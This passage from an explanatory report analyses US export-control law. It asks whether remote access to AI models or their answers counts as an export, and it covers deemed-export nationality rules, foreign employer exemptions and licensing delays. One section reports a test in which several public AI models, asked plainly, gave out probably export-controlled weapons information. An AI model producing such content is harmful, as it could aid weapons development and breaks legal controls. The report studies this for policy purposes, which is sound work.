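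The essay argues that distillation is only a possibility, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. It compares the problem to object code, which the EAR exclude from deemed exports even though a skilled programmer can, with a lot of effort, work backward from it to something like the source code. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because BIS wrote the object code exclusion into the regulations and has written nothing similar for AI. A better argument is that distillation takes a great many questions. A lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to revise a contract is not copying the model, and a company that fears copying can limit the number of questions or close suspicious accounts without knowing anyone's nationality.

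Section 744.22 of the EAR, the provision on foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited, could explain why BIS would want a license. But it applies only to exports, reexports and transfers, and a service does not become one of these because the danger is greater.

The critics have the stronger argument under the existing text, but BIS could change that text. The 2014 opinion also leaves room for a narrower claim about the technology in a model's answers.

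### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign persons who use the internet or another network to access an item under US jurisdiction, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the effect as a ban on such access to controlled items without a BIS license.

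The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, after less than 15 minutes of debate. All the votes against it came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, where a companion bill by Senator David McCormick, listed in WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*, had been waiting since December 2025. The House bill was still with the committee in August 2026, according to the tracking site PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

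Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein, both critics of the June order, argue that the House would not have voted for a bill giving BIS this power if BIS already had it. The vote is some evidence for this, but courts tend to give little weight to bills that never became law, and members may vote for a bill to clarify existing law as well as to change it. If the bill became law, BIS could require a license for an ordinary foreign customer of an AI company without having to show that a release had occurred, although it would still have to decide which models to control.

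### When a single answer is the export

A model's answer might count as an export even if using the model does not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote a missile guidance design.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether publicly available AI models would provide export-controlled information. Working with an expert who had done ITAR classification for the State Department, it asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct,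 and they did not measure how often a model would give such an answer.

Rozenshtein, more cautiously, says the EAR's definition of technology "arguably" covers model outputs. The release test fits outputs well, since a written answer reveals its contents to whoever reads it. BIS's statement about potential access does not help a developer once the model has produced the answer. But an argument about particular outputs does not justify banning the whole model. The Harvard essay points out that Lutnick did not name any outputs or any controlled item that they would help someone build. A dangerous answer does not exist until a user asks for it, so before then access to it is potential at most.

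Much of what a model writes repeats published information, which is exempt. Just Security's essay gives several reasons the exemption will not always apply. A model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published. Some information that counts as published under the EAR does not meet the ITAR's narrower test, which lists particular channels such as bookstores and public libraries. And a private reply to one user is not itself a publication.

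It is also unclear who the exporter would be. Just Security's essay says it should be the company that develops and runs the model, since that company decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent, so a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company. In its 2009 opinion, however, BIS said that a cloud provider generally does not export the data a customer creates with its computers, and that a customer abroad cannot be the exporter because it is not in the United States. If the same reasoning applied to a chatbot, there would be an export with no exporter. Just Security's answer is more natural because an AI developer has much more to do with the content than a cloud provider does, but neither BIS nor the State Department has given authoritative guidance.

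A developer that accepted this responsibility would struggle to carry it out. An expert can need hours to decide whether one technical document is controlled, and the answer also depends on who is reading it. Just Security gives the example of information that a company may send to a Canadian in Canada without a license. Giving the same information to a South African in the United States could be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia could be forbidden. A developer usually has no reliable way to check who is reading, as Anthropic found in June. Refusing every question in aerospace, manufacturing and the other controlled fields would make the product much less useful.

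The theory catches only those foreign users, customers as well as staff, whose questions draw out controlled information.

### What powers remain

BIS can send another "is informed" letter at any time. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it published a wider rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A letter that required a license for a model's weights would have a stronger legal basis than the June letter, which covered all access.

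BIS could also write a public rule. It has a temporary classification, the 0Y521 series, for items it wants to control while it decides where they belong on the list. Mayer Brown suggests using it for AI models once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold. Hoefer describes two ways to set a threshold. BIS could control only models that give an adversary something not available elsewhere, which would keep controls rare, or it could control any model with a dangerous ability, which is easier to administer but could cover nearly every advanced model. Such a rule would still apply to ordinary customers only if remote access counts as an export.

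One existing provision, section 744.6, does cover services. It requires Americans to get a license for work they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the work will do so. An AI company that knew a customer was using its model to develop a nerve agent could break this rule even if the model's answers contained only published information. The license requirement depends on the use and, for missiles, the country where the work takes place, so it gives no reason to sort users by citizenship. BIS made this point in the 2009 opinion.

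The Treasury Department has its own powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law, and its sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But Congress has barred using that law to control "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The Harvard essay notes that Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The essay also considers a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to communications technology and finds it a poor fit, because the order was meant to control imports.

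In November's chip rule, BIS took a different approach to remote access. It now requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Because the requirement covers shipments of chips, BIS doesn't have to settle whether renting them out is an export. When a developer runs its model on servers in the United States, there is no similar shipment to license.

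### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

A court came close to considering these questions in June. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23, while both models were offline. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada.

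Legion LegalTech said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond both the 2018 export control statute and the sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that using a model over the internet is not a release, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The last argument would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on the sanctions law, because the export control statute has no exception for informational materials.

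Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, which would stop enforcement during the case. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the case.

Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls and access returned. Its lawyers describe the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. One of them, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that, or on whether using a model is an export. The next challenger will have the same difficulty getting a ruling if the government again withdraws an order within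 weeks.

The table shows how the EAR apply to each kind of access today. "Covered" means that an export or release takes place, whether or not it needs a license.

| Kind of access | Clearly covered | Disputed | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding weights or source code | Sending either abroad; showing unpublished source code to a foreign person | Giving weights to a foreign person in the US (probably covered) | Permission to open the files that nobody uses |
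| Running an unreleased model at work | Showing a foreign person its unpublished code or training methods | A foreign person's use of the model alone | Use by US citizens and green-card holders in the US |
| Using a released model remotely | Nothing | Use from abroad, or by a foreign person in the US (probably not covered) | Use by US citizens and green-card holders in the US |
| Receiving one answer | Nothing, as BIS has given no guidance on AI | Unpublished controlled technology in the answer (probably covered) | Published information |

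## How the rules assign a country to each employee

When a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, there is no shipping address, so it has to work out which country the technology has gone to. The Commerce and State departments use different tests, so one person can count as Canadian for a chip design and as both Canadian and Iranian for a missile part.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses the simpler test. It treats a release as an export only to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

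The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) treat a release of technical data (controlled information about weapons) to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident (22 C.F.R. § 120.50).

Neither test assigns a country based on birthplace alone. Someone who was born in Tehran to French parents but never had Iranian citizenship does not count as Iranian.

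### An Iranian-born Canadian in California

Suppose an engineer grew up in Iran, moved to Toronto and became a Canadian citizen, but kept her Iranian citizenship. An American company hires her to work in California on a temporary visa. She has no green card, so she is a foreign person.

For civilian technology, an Iranian employee who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, because her Canadian citizenship came last. Most of the technology on the Commerce Department's control list can go to Canada without a license, so her employer can usually share it with her without one. If she had come straight from Iran without becoming Canadian, her employer would have needed a license for most of the list under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Iran export controls*. The Treasury Department has separate sanctions on Iran, which can require another license.

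Permanent residency works the same way as citizenship. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain, who counts as British whether he is at a plant in Britain, visiting Germany or in the United States. If he later becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport, he still counts as British. A work permit or student visa in a third country does not change the country the rules assign to him.

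In November 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected a newly published rule whose introduction had misstated the agency's test. The introduction told exporters to go by a person's citizenship even when that person had permanent residency in another country. The correction appears in the agency's *"Deemed Export" Questions and Answers*.

An employer unsure of someone's status can ask BIS to decide where the person's "stronger ties" lie. BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. According to its FAQs, a case may be uncertain if there are signs that the person is involved with, for example, a foreign missile or nuclear program.

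Sometimes a person's employer matters more than their nationality. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that can receive American technology only under a license. BIS treats an Indian engineer who used to work for a listed organization like any other Indian. But if he is only on sabbatical from it, BIS treats a release to him as a release to the organization, so his American hosts need a license even for technology that could otherwise go to India without one.

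Under the rules for weapons data, the engineer in California counts as both Canadian and Iranian. The State Department normally refuses licenses for countries on its proscribed list, which includes Iran, so she cannot work with the data. Giving up her Iranian citizenship would not help, because the regulation also counts citizenships a person "has held". A green card would solve the problem under both sets of rules.

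The difference matters at AI companies because they test new models for weapons-related capabilities. Suppose a tester is a Canadian citizen who used to be a Chinese citizen, and the model gives her an answer that contains controlled information. If the answer falls under the EAR, the company has exported it to Canada, probably without needing a license. If it falls under the ITAR, the company has exported it to both Canada and China, and the State Department has a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals, according to Just Security.

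Lutnick's order of June 12 covered foreign persons of every nationality, so neither test affected who was covered. The tests would matter again if BIS restricted a model only for certain countries, such as those under a US arms embargo. Counts of researchers by the country of their first degree would then not reliably show who was affected, because a graduate of a Chinese university who had become a permanent resident of Singapore would count as Singaporean.

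### The dispute over country of birth

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) argued that the most-recent-status test was too easy to get around. It gave the example of a person born in Iran who had become a Canadian citizen. An employer could give her controlled technology without government review, even if she was still an Iranian citizen. If she had instead come directly from Iran on an H-1B visa, BIS would have required a license application and screened her.

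In 1998, the State Department urged BIS to consider place of birth, because people from countries that sponsored terrorism might travel on European passports or hold several nationalities. BIS could not tell the inspector general whether it had ever replied.

The inspector general recommended that employers apply for a license whenever a foreign employee was born in a country for which the technology was controlled, regardless of the employee's current citizenship. BIS answered that citizenship traditionally showed a substantial personal connection to a country, and that its license reviews already examined an applicant's contacts. But BIS did those reviews only when an employer applied, and its test did not require an application for an Iranian-born Canadian.

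The inspector general and BIS also disagreed about how far export restrictions on a country should apply to its nationals in the United States. A BIS lawyer had concluded in 1997 that laws against exports to Iran and Iraq did not stop BIS from licensing releases of technology to Iranians and Iraqis in the United States, as long as nobody knew that the technology would go on to those countries. Between October 1999 and June 2003, BIS approved 78 of 107 such applications. The inspector general thought this 73 percent approval rate was hard to reconcile with a general policy of denial, since the deemed export rule was meant to treat a release to a person as an export to that person's country.

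In March 2005, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public about the birthplace proposal in *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2005). The same notice covered a one-word change to the definition of "use", which alarmed universities just as much. BIS controls technology for the use of some laboratory equipment, and it defined use as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. The inspector general wanted to replace "and" with "or". Under the existing definition, a foreign student who learned only to operate a machine had not received controlled technology, but under the proposed one her professor might need a license to teach her how to operate it. The inspector general had visited two universities with large fermenters, which can grow germs for weapons as well as for medicine, and found that students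 and staff could usually get into those facilities.

*COGR's Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), a joint paper by two university associations, had already expressed "grave concern" the previous summer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 311 comments by the close of the comment period, including from 88 academic institutions, 25 trade associations and 22 companies. Its *Record of Comments* lists letters signed by the presidents of Harvard, Yale, Princeton and MIT, and by Robert Gates, a former CIA director who was then president of Texas A&M University. IBM, Boeing, Intel and General Electric also wrote, as did the Canadian government, Australia's defense department and the federal agency that enforces US employment discrimination law.

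Almost every comment opposed using country of birth. Many argued that citizenship is a better sign of loyalty because people can choose it, unlike their birthplace. Others said the inspector general had produced no evidence that the change would improve security. Some pointed out that visa officers already screened foreign students and workers. Multinational companies warned that sorting staff by birthplace could break discrimination and privacy laws at home and abroad.

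Business groups also objected to the cost. According to the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC Leads Business Opposition to Deemed Export Proposal* (2005), companies would have had to ask all their employees where they were born and then apply for more licenses, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The council's president, William Reinsch, who had run the Commerce Department's export control office under President Clinton, said the proposal would do little, if anything, for national security.

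The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the proposal on May 31, 2006. It accepted the argument about loyalty in *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006), writing that many people have ethnic ties to a country but owe no loyalty to the state where they were born, and that becoming a citizen or permanent resident elsewhere is good evidence of allegiance to the new country. BIS also kept the word "and" in the definition of "use." It referred broader complaints, including calls to abolish the deemed export rule, to a new advisory committee.

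The critics were right to object to using birthplace, which would have treated people who left Iran as infants the same as people who still had close ties to it. But the inspector general had found a real gap in how the rules treated people who were still Iranian citizens. BIS could have closed it by counting every current citizenship, as the State Department did, without asking about birthplace. Instead, it relied on the "stronger ties" review, which normally begins only if an employer has doubts and asks for one. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it put the most-recent-status test into the regulation itself.

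### The same engineer in Toronto

The engineer moves to her company's Canadian subsidiary, which has received controlled technology from California. The rules for civilian technology count her as Canadian, so a release to her in Canada is not a deemed reexport, and the subsidiary can show her whatever it was allowed to receive.

Her colleague is a Chinese citizen on a Canadian work permit, which makes him a third-country national. Releasing technology to him is, on the face of it, a reexport to China. Under BIS's older questions and answers, the American parent must apply for the license if it plans to share the technology with him. If the Canadian company received the technology first and then decides to show it to him, the Canadian company must apply.

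It is harder to tell whether American rules cover technology that the Toronto office develops itself. BIS says this depends on whether the work draws on or is mixed with controlled American technology, and on how large the American share is. A research office that builds on its parent's unpublished methods could therefore need an American license before showing a Chinese employee work done entirely in Canada.

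The Canadian company can often avoid the license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not deemed reexports*, section 734.20 of the EAR, contains several safe harbors for foreign employers. All of them require that the employer had permission to receive the technology or did not need it.

- The employer can share the technology if it knows that the employee's most recent country could receive it without a license or under a license exception.
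- It can share the technology with a regular employee who is a national only of countries in Country Group A:5, which are mostly close US allies. The release has to take place in one of those countries or in the United States.
- It can share the technology with a regular employee of any other nationality if it has procedures to stop the technology from leaking and the employee has passed a security check. The release has to take place in a country where the employer operates or in the United States.

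BIS added India to Group A:5 in 2018, so a London company can normally show controlled technology to an Indian employee without a license if he has no other nationality.

The safe harbor for other nationalities matters most for the Chinese colleague. The security check can be a clearance from the Canadian government. If he has no clearance, the company can screen him for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home or salary there, business relationships, and recent contact with its agents or citizens. If the company finds such contacts, it must presume he is a risk unless BIS decides otherwise. It must also have him sign a nondisclosure agreement, keep the screening records for at least five years, and show them to BIS on request.

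The Canadian subsidiary of a San Francisco company can clear a Chinese engineer itself, without asking the US government, because nationality alone does not bar access under the rule. If the same engineer moves to the parent company, the parent needs a license that names him. The American employer therefore has less discretion than its Canadian subsidiary, even though the US government supervises it more closely.

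None of the safe harbors would have helped a foreign office in June 2026, because they let an employer share only what it is already allowed to have. Lutnick's first letter required a license before any foreign office could receive Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

### Weapons data and "substantive contacts"

Under the ITAR, the engineer still counts as both Iranian and Canadian when she works in Toronto. The State Department has its own exemption for the staff of foreign employers, section 126.18. The eCFR has the current text under the title *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*.

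The easier part of the exemption covers regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. An employee does not qualify while she is an Iranian citizen. The other part lets an employer rely on a host government clearance, or on the same kind of screening for substantive contacts that BIS later adopted. A company may use this part only if domestic law prevents it from using the easier one, as Canadian discrimination law probably does.

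The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), the notice that created the exemption, explains how to judge contacts. Having a relative in a proscribed country does not disqualify an employee if there is no risk that the data will leak, and neither does travel there. But the employer has to know about the travel and assess it, and contacts with that country's officials need closer scrutiny, even if the official is a relative. So the engineer might still pass if she visits her parents in Tehran every summer, but she might not if her brother works for an Iranian ministry.

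State also agreed that someone who has given up the old citizenship would not need screening. Renouncing her Iranian citizenship would therefore help the engineer in Toronto, but it would not help her in California.

The table shows how she fares in each place.

| | Civilian technology (EAR) | Weapons data (ITAR), still an Iranian citizen | Weapons data (ITAR), Iranian citizenship given up |
|---|---|---|---|
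| California | Counts as Canadian; usually no license | Counts as Canadian and Iranian; State normally refuses | Counts as Canadian and Iranian; State normally refuses |
| Toronto | No deemed reexport | Needs a clearance or screening | Covered as a Canadian, without screening |

State limited the exemption to regular employees, reasoning that a company vets long-term staff more carefully and bears more responsibility for them. After complaints, it extended the exemption to contract workers who work full time and only for that company, under its direction. It declined to include universities.

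One commenter wanted State to keep the old standard and cited three men whom the government had recently prosecuted in connection with sensitive defense information: Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. State replied that all three were naturalized US citizens, so no rule about foreign employees would have applied to them. It added that they would have failed the screening for substantive contacts. Both points support screening employees by their conduct rather than their nationality.

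### When foreign law forbids the sorting

Before 2011, a foreign company with American weapons data had to treat employees who were citizens of its own country differently according to what other citizenships they held. That is illegal in many countries. This conflict with local law was most open in Canada and Australia, because both have large immigrant populations and defense industries that depend on American parts.

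In 2004 General Motors and General Dynamics agreed to a $20 million settlement with the US State Department over alleged violations at GM's former military vehicle business, which General Dynamics had bought the year before. The charges included giving employees who were dual or third-country nationals access to technical data without approval. After that, Canadian contractors had good reason to find out where their employees held citizenship.

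Quebec's charter of rights forbids employers to discriminate by ethnic or national origin. Bell Helicopter, which has a plant near Montreal, faced a complaint to the province's human rights commission over keeping a worker off US military work because of his origins. If the company had given him the data for that work, it would have risked a US penalty.

Some Australian companies asked in advance for permission to sort employees by nationality. State discrimination laws allow tribunals to grant temporary exemptions, and Boeing's Australian business obtained one in Queensland in 2003. ADI, an Australian arms maker and shipbuilder, obtained one in Western Australia two years later. The exemptions made it lawful for the companies to ask about nationality and keep certain employees away from American data, on conditions meant to protect the people affected.

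British law would also cover this conduct, because the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality as well as ethnic and national origins. EU law is less strict about nationality itself. The main EU directive on race discrimination protects ethnic origin but does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, although EU citizens have a separate right to equal treatment at work in other member states. A French company could probably exclude an Iranian citizen from a project with less legal risk than a French citizen of Iranian descent.

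By 2011 the State Department accepted that there was a problem with its existing rule on dual and third-country nationals. Most of the 32 parties that commented on its proposal complained about that rule, and many cited conflicts with foreign human rights laws. One comment came from a group representing 21 nations. The law firm Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) says the old requirements had effectively forced companies to collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth. A large American aerospace firm asked State to return to its pre-1999 rules, under which dual nationals working for an approved foreign company needed no extra license. State refused, citing policy implications outside the department.

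Screening employees for contacts lets companies comply without excluding anyone because of their passport. The US government has since agreed on how British and Canadian companies should apply the State Department exemption. BIS accepts those arrangements for civilian technology too, along with separate ones for Australian and Dutch companies.

But the screening does not end the conflict. Immigrants from a proscribed country are much more likely than their colleagues to travel there, own property there or talk regularly to its citizens, including their own families. A court could see screening for these ties as indirect discrimination, which many countries forbid unless the employer can justify it. Privacy law is another difficulty, because the company has to keep records of employees' foreign ties and give them to American officials on request. The State Department answered the privacy objection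 by comparing itself to a foreign police force that receives information across a border and has a duty to protect it. That may not satisfy a privacy regulator concerned with whether the employer may hand over the records at all.

### How other governments treat foreign staff at home

Few countries have copied the American rule, and those that control releases inside their borders do not all go by nationality.

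Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 makes it an offense to supply listed military or dual-use technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. The act does not count Australian citizens and permanent residents as foreign persons, and it exempts citizens and permanent residents of the United States, Britain and 25 other listed countries. An employer in Sydney would therefore need no permit to share the technology with a Canadian engineer, but might need one for a Chinese engineer. The act was one of the conditions for an American export-control exemption under AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

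Japan bases its controls on who has influence over the person. Its older rule covered transfers to non-residents, and a foreigner who took a job in Japan or stayed for six months generally became a resident, with whom companies could share technology freely. Since May 2022, the economy ministry has also required a license for some transfers to residents who work for a foreign government or company, get a large part of their income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions in Japan. The test also applies to Japanese citizens, so sharing technology with a Japanese professor on a foreign government's payroll can require a license, while sharing it with a Chinese engineer who works only for a Japanese company ordinarily does not.

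The European Union has no general deemed export rule. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods covers technology that leaves the EU, so a German company can show a controlled design to an Iranian employee in Munich without an EU export license, but would need one to email him the design while he was visiting Tehran. There is a narrow exception for technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, which can apply when someone in the EU gives such help to a visitor who lives outside it.

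China's Export Control Law of 2020 is broader as written. It covers sending controlled items out of the country and any supply of them by Chinese citizens or organizations to foreign organizations or individuals. That wording has no geographic limit, so it could apply when a company in Shanghai shows controlled technology to an American on its staff. China's separate technology export rules, which the commerce ministry uses for its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, define an export as moving technology out of China through trade, investment or cooperation. Under that definition, a company can let a foreign employee in China work with restricted technology and needs permission only when the technology leaves the country.

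## Getting a license for one employee

Once an employer knows which country the rules assign an employee to, it can work out whether it needs a license before sharing technology with her. It needs one to let the engineer from China read the chip manufacturing file in San Francisco. Her H-1B visa lets her work in the United States but does not cover the file. The license covers particular technology for a stated purpose, so the employer may need a second one if she moves to another project.

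### Checks before the application

An employer checks whether the technology is on the Commerce Control List, whether sending it to the employee's country requires a license, and whether a license exception applies, according to *Export Controls* (2011), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). A license exception is a standing rule that allows some exports without an application.

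The second check usually shows that an engineer who counts as Canadian needs no license. Much of the list does require one for a Chinese citizen. Some license exceptions cover releases to nationals of partner countries, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

Classifying the technology comes first and can be the slowest step. Employers may do it themselves or, if unsure, ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official answer. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* puts the average response time at 201 days, more than five times as long as BIS took to decide a license application that year. In 2011 the average was about 28 days, according to the BIS *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2011*. An AI company with an unusual chip design could now wait half a year to learn whether it has to apply for a license.

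Even official advice can be wrong. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) applied for 37 deemed export licenses after the Commerce Department advised it on what counts as technology for the "use" of equipment. The department processed the applications over 17 months, then told NIH it no longer needed to apply. GAO noted that the definition had not changed in the meantime.

### The application and its reviewers

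The application identifies the technology, its number on the control list, the destination, the recipient and the end use. For a deemed export, the employer must also include the employee's resume, visa type and list of publications. The destination is the country that the rules assign to the employee, and the end use is the work she will do, so the employer has to describe her job in some detail.

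GAO found that one application could list several people, and that an employer could file several applications for one person who needed different technologies. Just Security more recently reported that each application covers one person. The difference hardly matters for a company with a few foreign hires a year, but it would matter a great deal if a company suddenly needed licenses for hundreds of employees.

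A BIS licensing officer first checks that the application is complete and that the names and addresses are real. The officer then confirms that the technology matches its list entry, that the stated use makes sense for it, and that the recipient is allowed to receive it. BIS's enforcement staff may make a recommendation, and a senior officer must approve the decision. *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, describes these steps. The auditors examined 76 of the 17,801 licenses that BIS approved for China over five years and found none that broke the rules, but they did not assess how long the decisions took.

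The Defense, State and Energy departments also review applications:

- Defense looks at technical, policy and intelligence concerns. It sends some cases to the Army, Navy or Air Force, and asks the Defense Intelligence Agency about people from certain countries.
- State considers whether the technology could contribute to the spread of weapons.
- Energy reviews nuclear technology and some other kinds, mostly through its national laboratories.

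The FBI searches its records if the Commerce Department asks. Much of the review of an employee relies on her resume, which officials read for signs that she might pass the technology on.

Executive Order 12981 sets the deadlines for license decisions, and Congress made them law in 2018. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the sequence. BIS has nine days for its first review, and the other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials from the four departments and, if necessary, to a more senior one. Of almost 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, the first committee reviewed 614 and the second 45. BIS must decide every application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting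 for the applicant to answer questions.

BIS can approve the application, deny it or return it without action. It usually returns an application because it is incomplete or the exporter needs no license. In fiscal 2023 BIS approved 85 percent of all applications, returned 13 percent and denied 2 percent. GAO found that almost every approved deemed export license came with security conditions for the employer to carry out.

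Until the approval arrives, the employer must keep the employee away from the controlled work, and her colleagues must not explain the controlled technology to her. She can still do anything that needs no license.

### Licenses and work visas

GAO compared licenses with H-1B visas for nationals of 13 "countries of concern" in fiscal years 2004 to 2009. The government approved about 1.05 million H-1B visas for them in engineering, computing and the physical and life sciences. The Commerce Department licensed releases to 3,178 people from those countries, about one for every 330 visas. The yearly number fell from 655 in 2004 to 375 in 2005, then rose to 568 by 2009. Computers, telecommunications, information security and electronics accounted for more than 80 percent of the licenses.

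GAO did not name the countries in its public report, but two of them are almost certainly China and India, whose citizens receive most H-1B visas.

The first, presumably China, had 2,184 licensed people and about 149,000 visas, or one licensed person for every 68 visas. The second had 444 licensed people and about 818,000 visas, or one for roughly every 1,840. Chinese employees were therefore about 27 times as likely to have a license, which fits the stricter controls on technology for China. They made up 55 percent of licensed people from all countries.

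Employers may have been following the rules despite the low totals, because most H-1B workers never need controlled technology and license exceptions cover some who do. The department told GAO that licenses covered about 0.3 percent of these visa holders, the same share as for ordinary exports. GAO replied that the department had given no reason why the two shares should match.

GAO had better evidence that some employers were failing to apply. The department had planned to brief about 300 companies and universities on the rule but reached only about 11 percent. Officials and company representatives said many small and medium-sized companies, particularly in biotechnology, did not know the rule existed. The department had also nearly stopped looking for unlicensed cases among overseas visa applications, screening 150 in fiscal 2009 compared with 54,000 in 2001. It fined only 14 companies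 in six years, for a total of about $2.3 million. AI start-ups may also be unaware of the rule, because few have handled listed technology before.

Employers who did apply usually got a license. The department approved 822 of 825 requests in 2001, the year an earlier GAO audit examined. That count probably leaves out returned applications, since BIS returned about one in six applications of all kinds in 2002.

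As of April 2024, the latest deemed export statistics listed on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website covered 2018 to 2022. A BIS analysis of trade with Taiwan allows a rough estimate of the total for 2022. Employers filed six applications for Taiwanese nationals that year, all of which BIS approved, and these made up 0.4 percent of deemed export and reexport applications worldwide. Allowing for rounding, the total was between about 1,300 and 1,700, which would be around 4 percent of all the applications BIS handles in a year.

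### The backlog

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes an average processing time for all license applications together. The fiscal 2002 figures come from its report for that year, and the fiscal 2021 figures come from *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The latest figures are in the BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

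| Year | Applications processed | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2002 | 10,767 | 39 |
| Fiscal 2011 | 25,093 | 30 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 41,446 | 26 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 |

BIS decided about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023 and took over three weeks longer on each, on average. In its 2025 report, it still called its processing expeditious, noting that the average was well under the 90-day limit and close to the 60 days of 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, wrote that processing times were the longest in more than 30 years. Sales to allies also slowed, with licenses to export chips to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain taking an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics'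 *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

Companies describe much longer waits. CSIS surveyed 31 exporters between January and March 2026, two thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. Fifty-six percent reported average reviews of over 180 days, and a third reported at least 300. Respondents also complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports, and these complaints are the only recent evidence that bears directly on employees. The survey was distributed by trade associations that want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences were more likely to answer, so the typical wait is probably shorter than these figures suggest.

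The official average of 62 days, by contrast, probably understates the wait, because it leaves out applications that are still pending, however long they have waited. Several companies told CSIS that officials were holding applications for China at the last stage until BIS's leaders settled their policy. If so, the average omits the slowest cases. An employer that applies for a Chinese engineer would be wise to plan for six months or more.

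Part of the delay comes from a shortage of staff. The Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its workforce, according to a July letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter also cites reports that BIS is holding routine applications indefinitely. In June 2025, GAO found that BIS had 585 funded positions and no long-term workforce plan. Shutdowns make the delay worse. During a lapse in federal funding, BIS gave priority to applications urgent for national security or safety, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety*. An application for a new hire at a software company would rarely qualify.

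Licensing showed little sign of improvement by August 2026. Some members of a trade group had applications pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). Most respondents said comparable licenses took one to three months before the current administration. Only 30 percent believed BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent.

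Employers also struggle to find out where an application stands. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to get an update. Without an update, a company cannot tell a new employee when she can start the work it hired her for.

### Chinese nationals and weapons data

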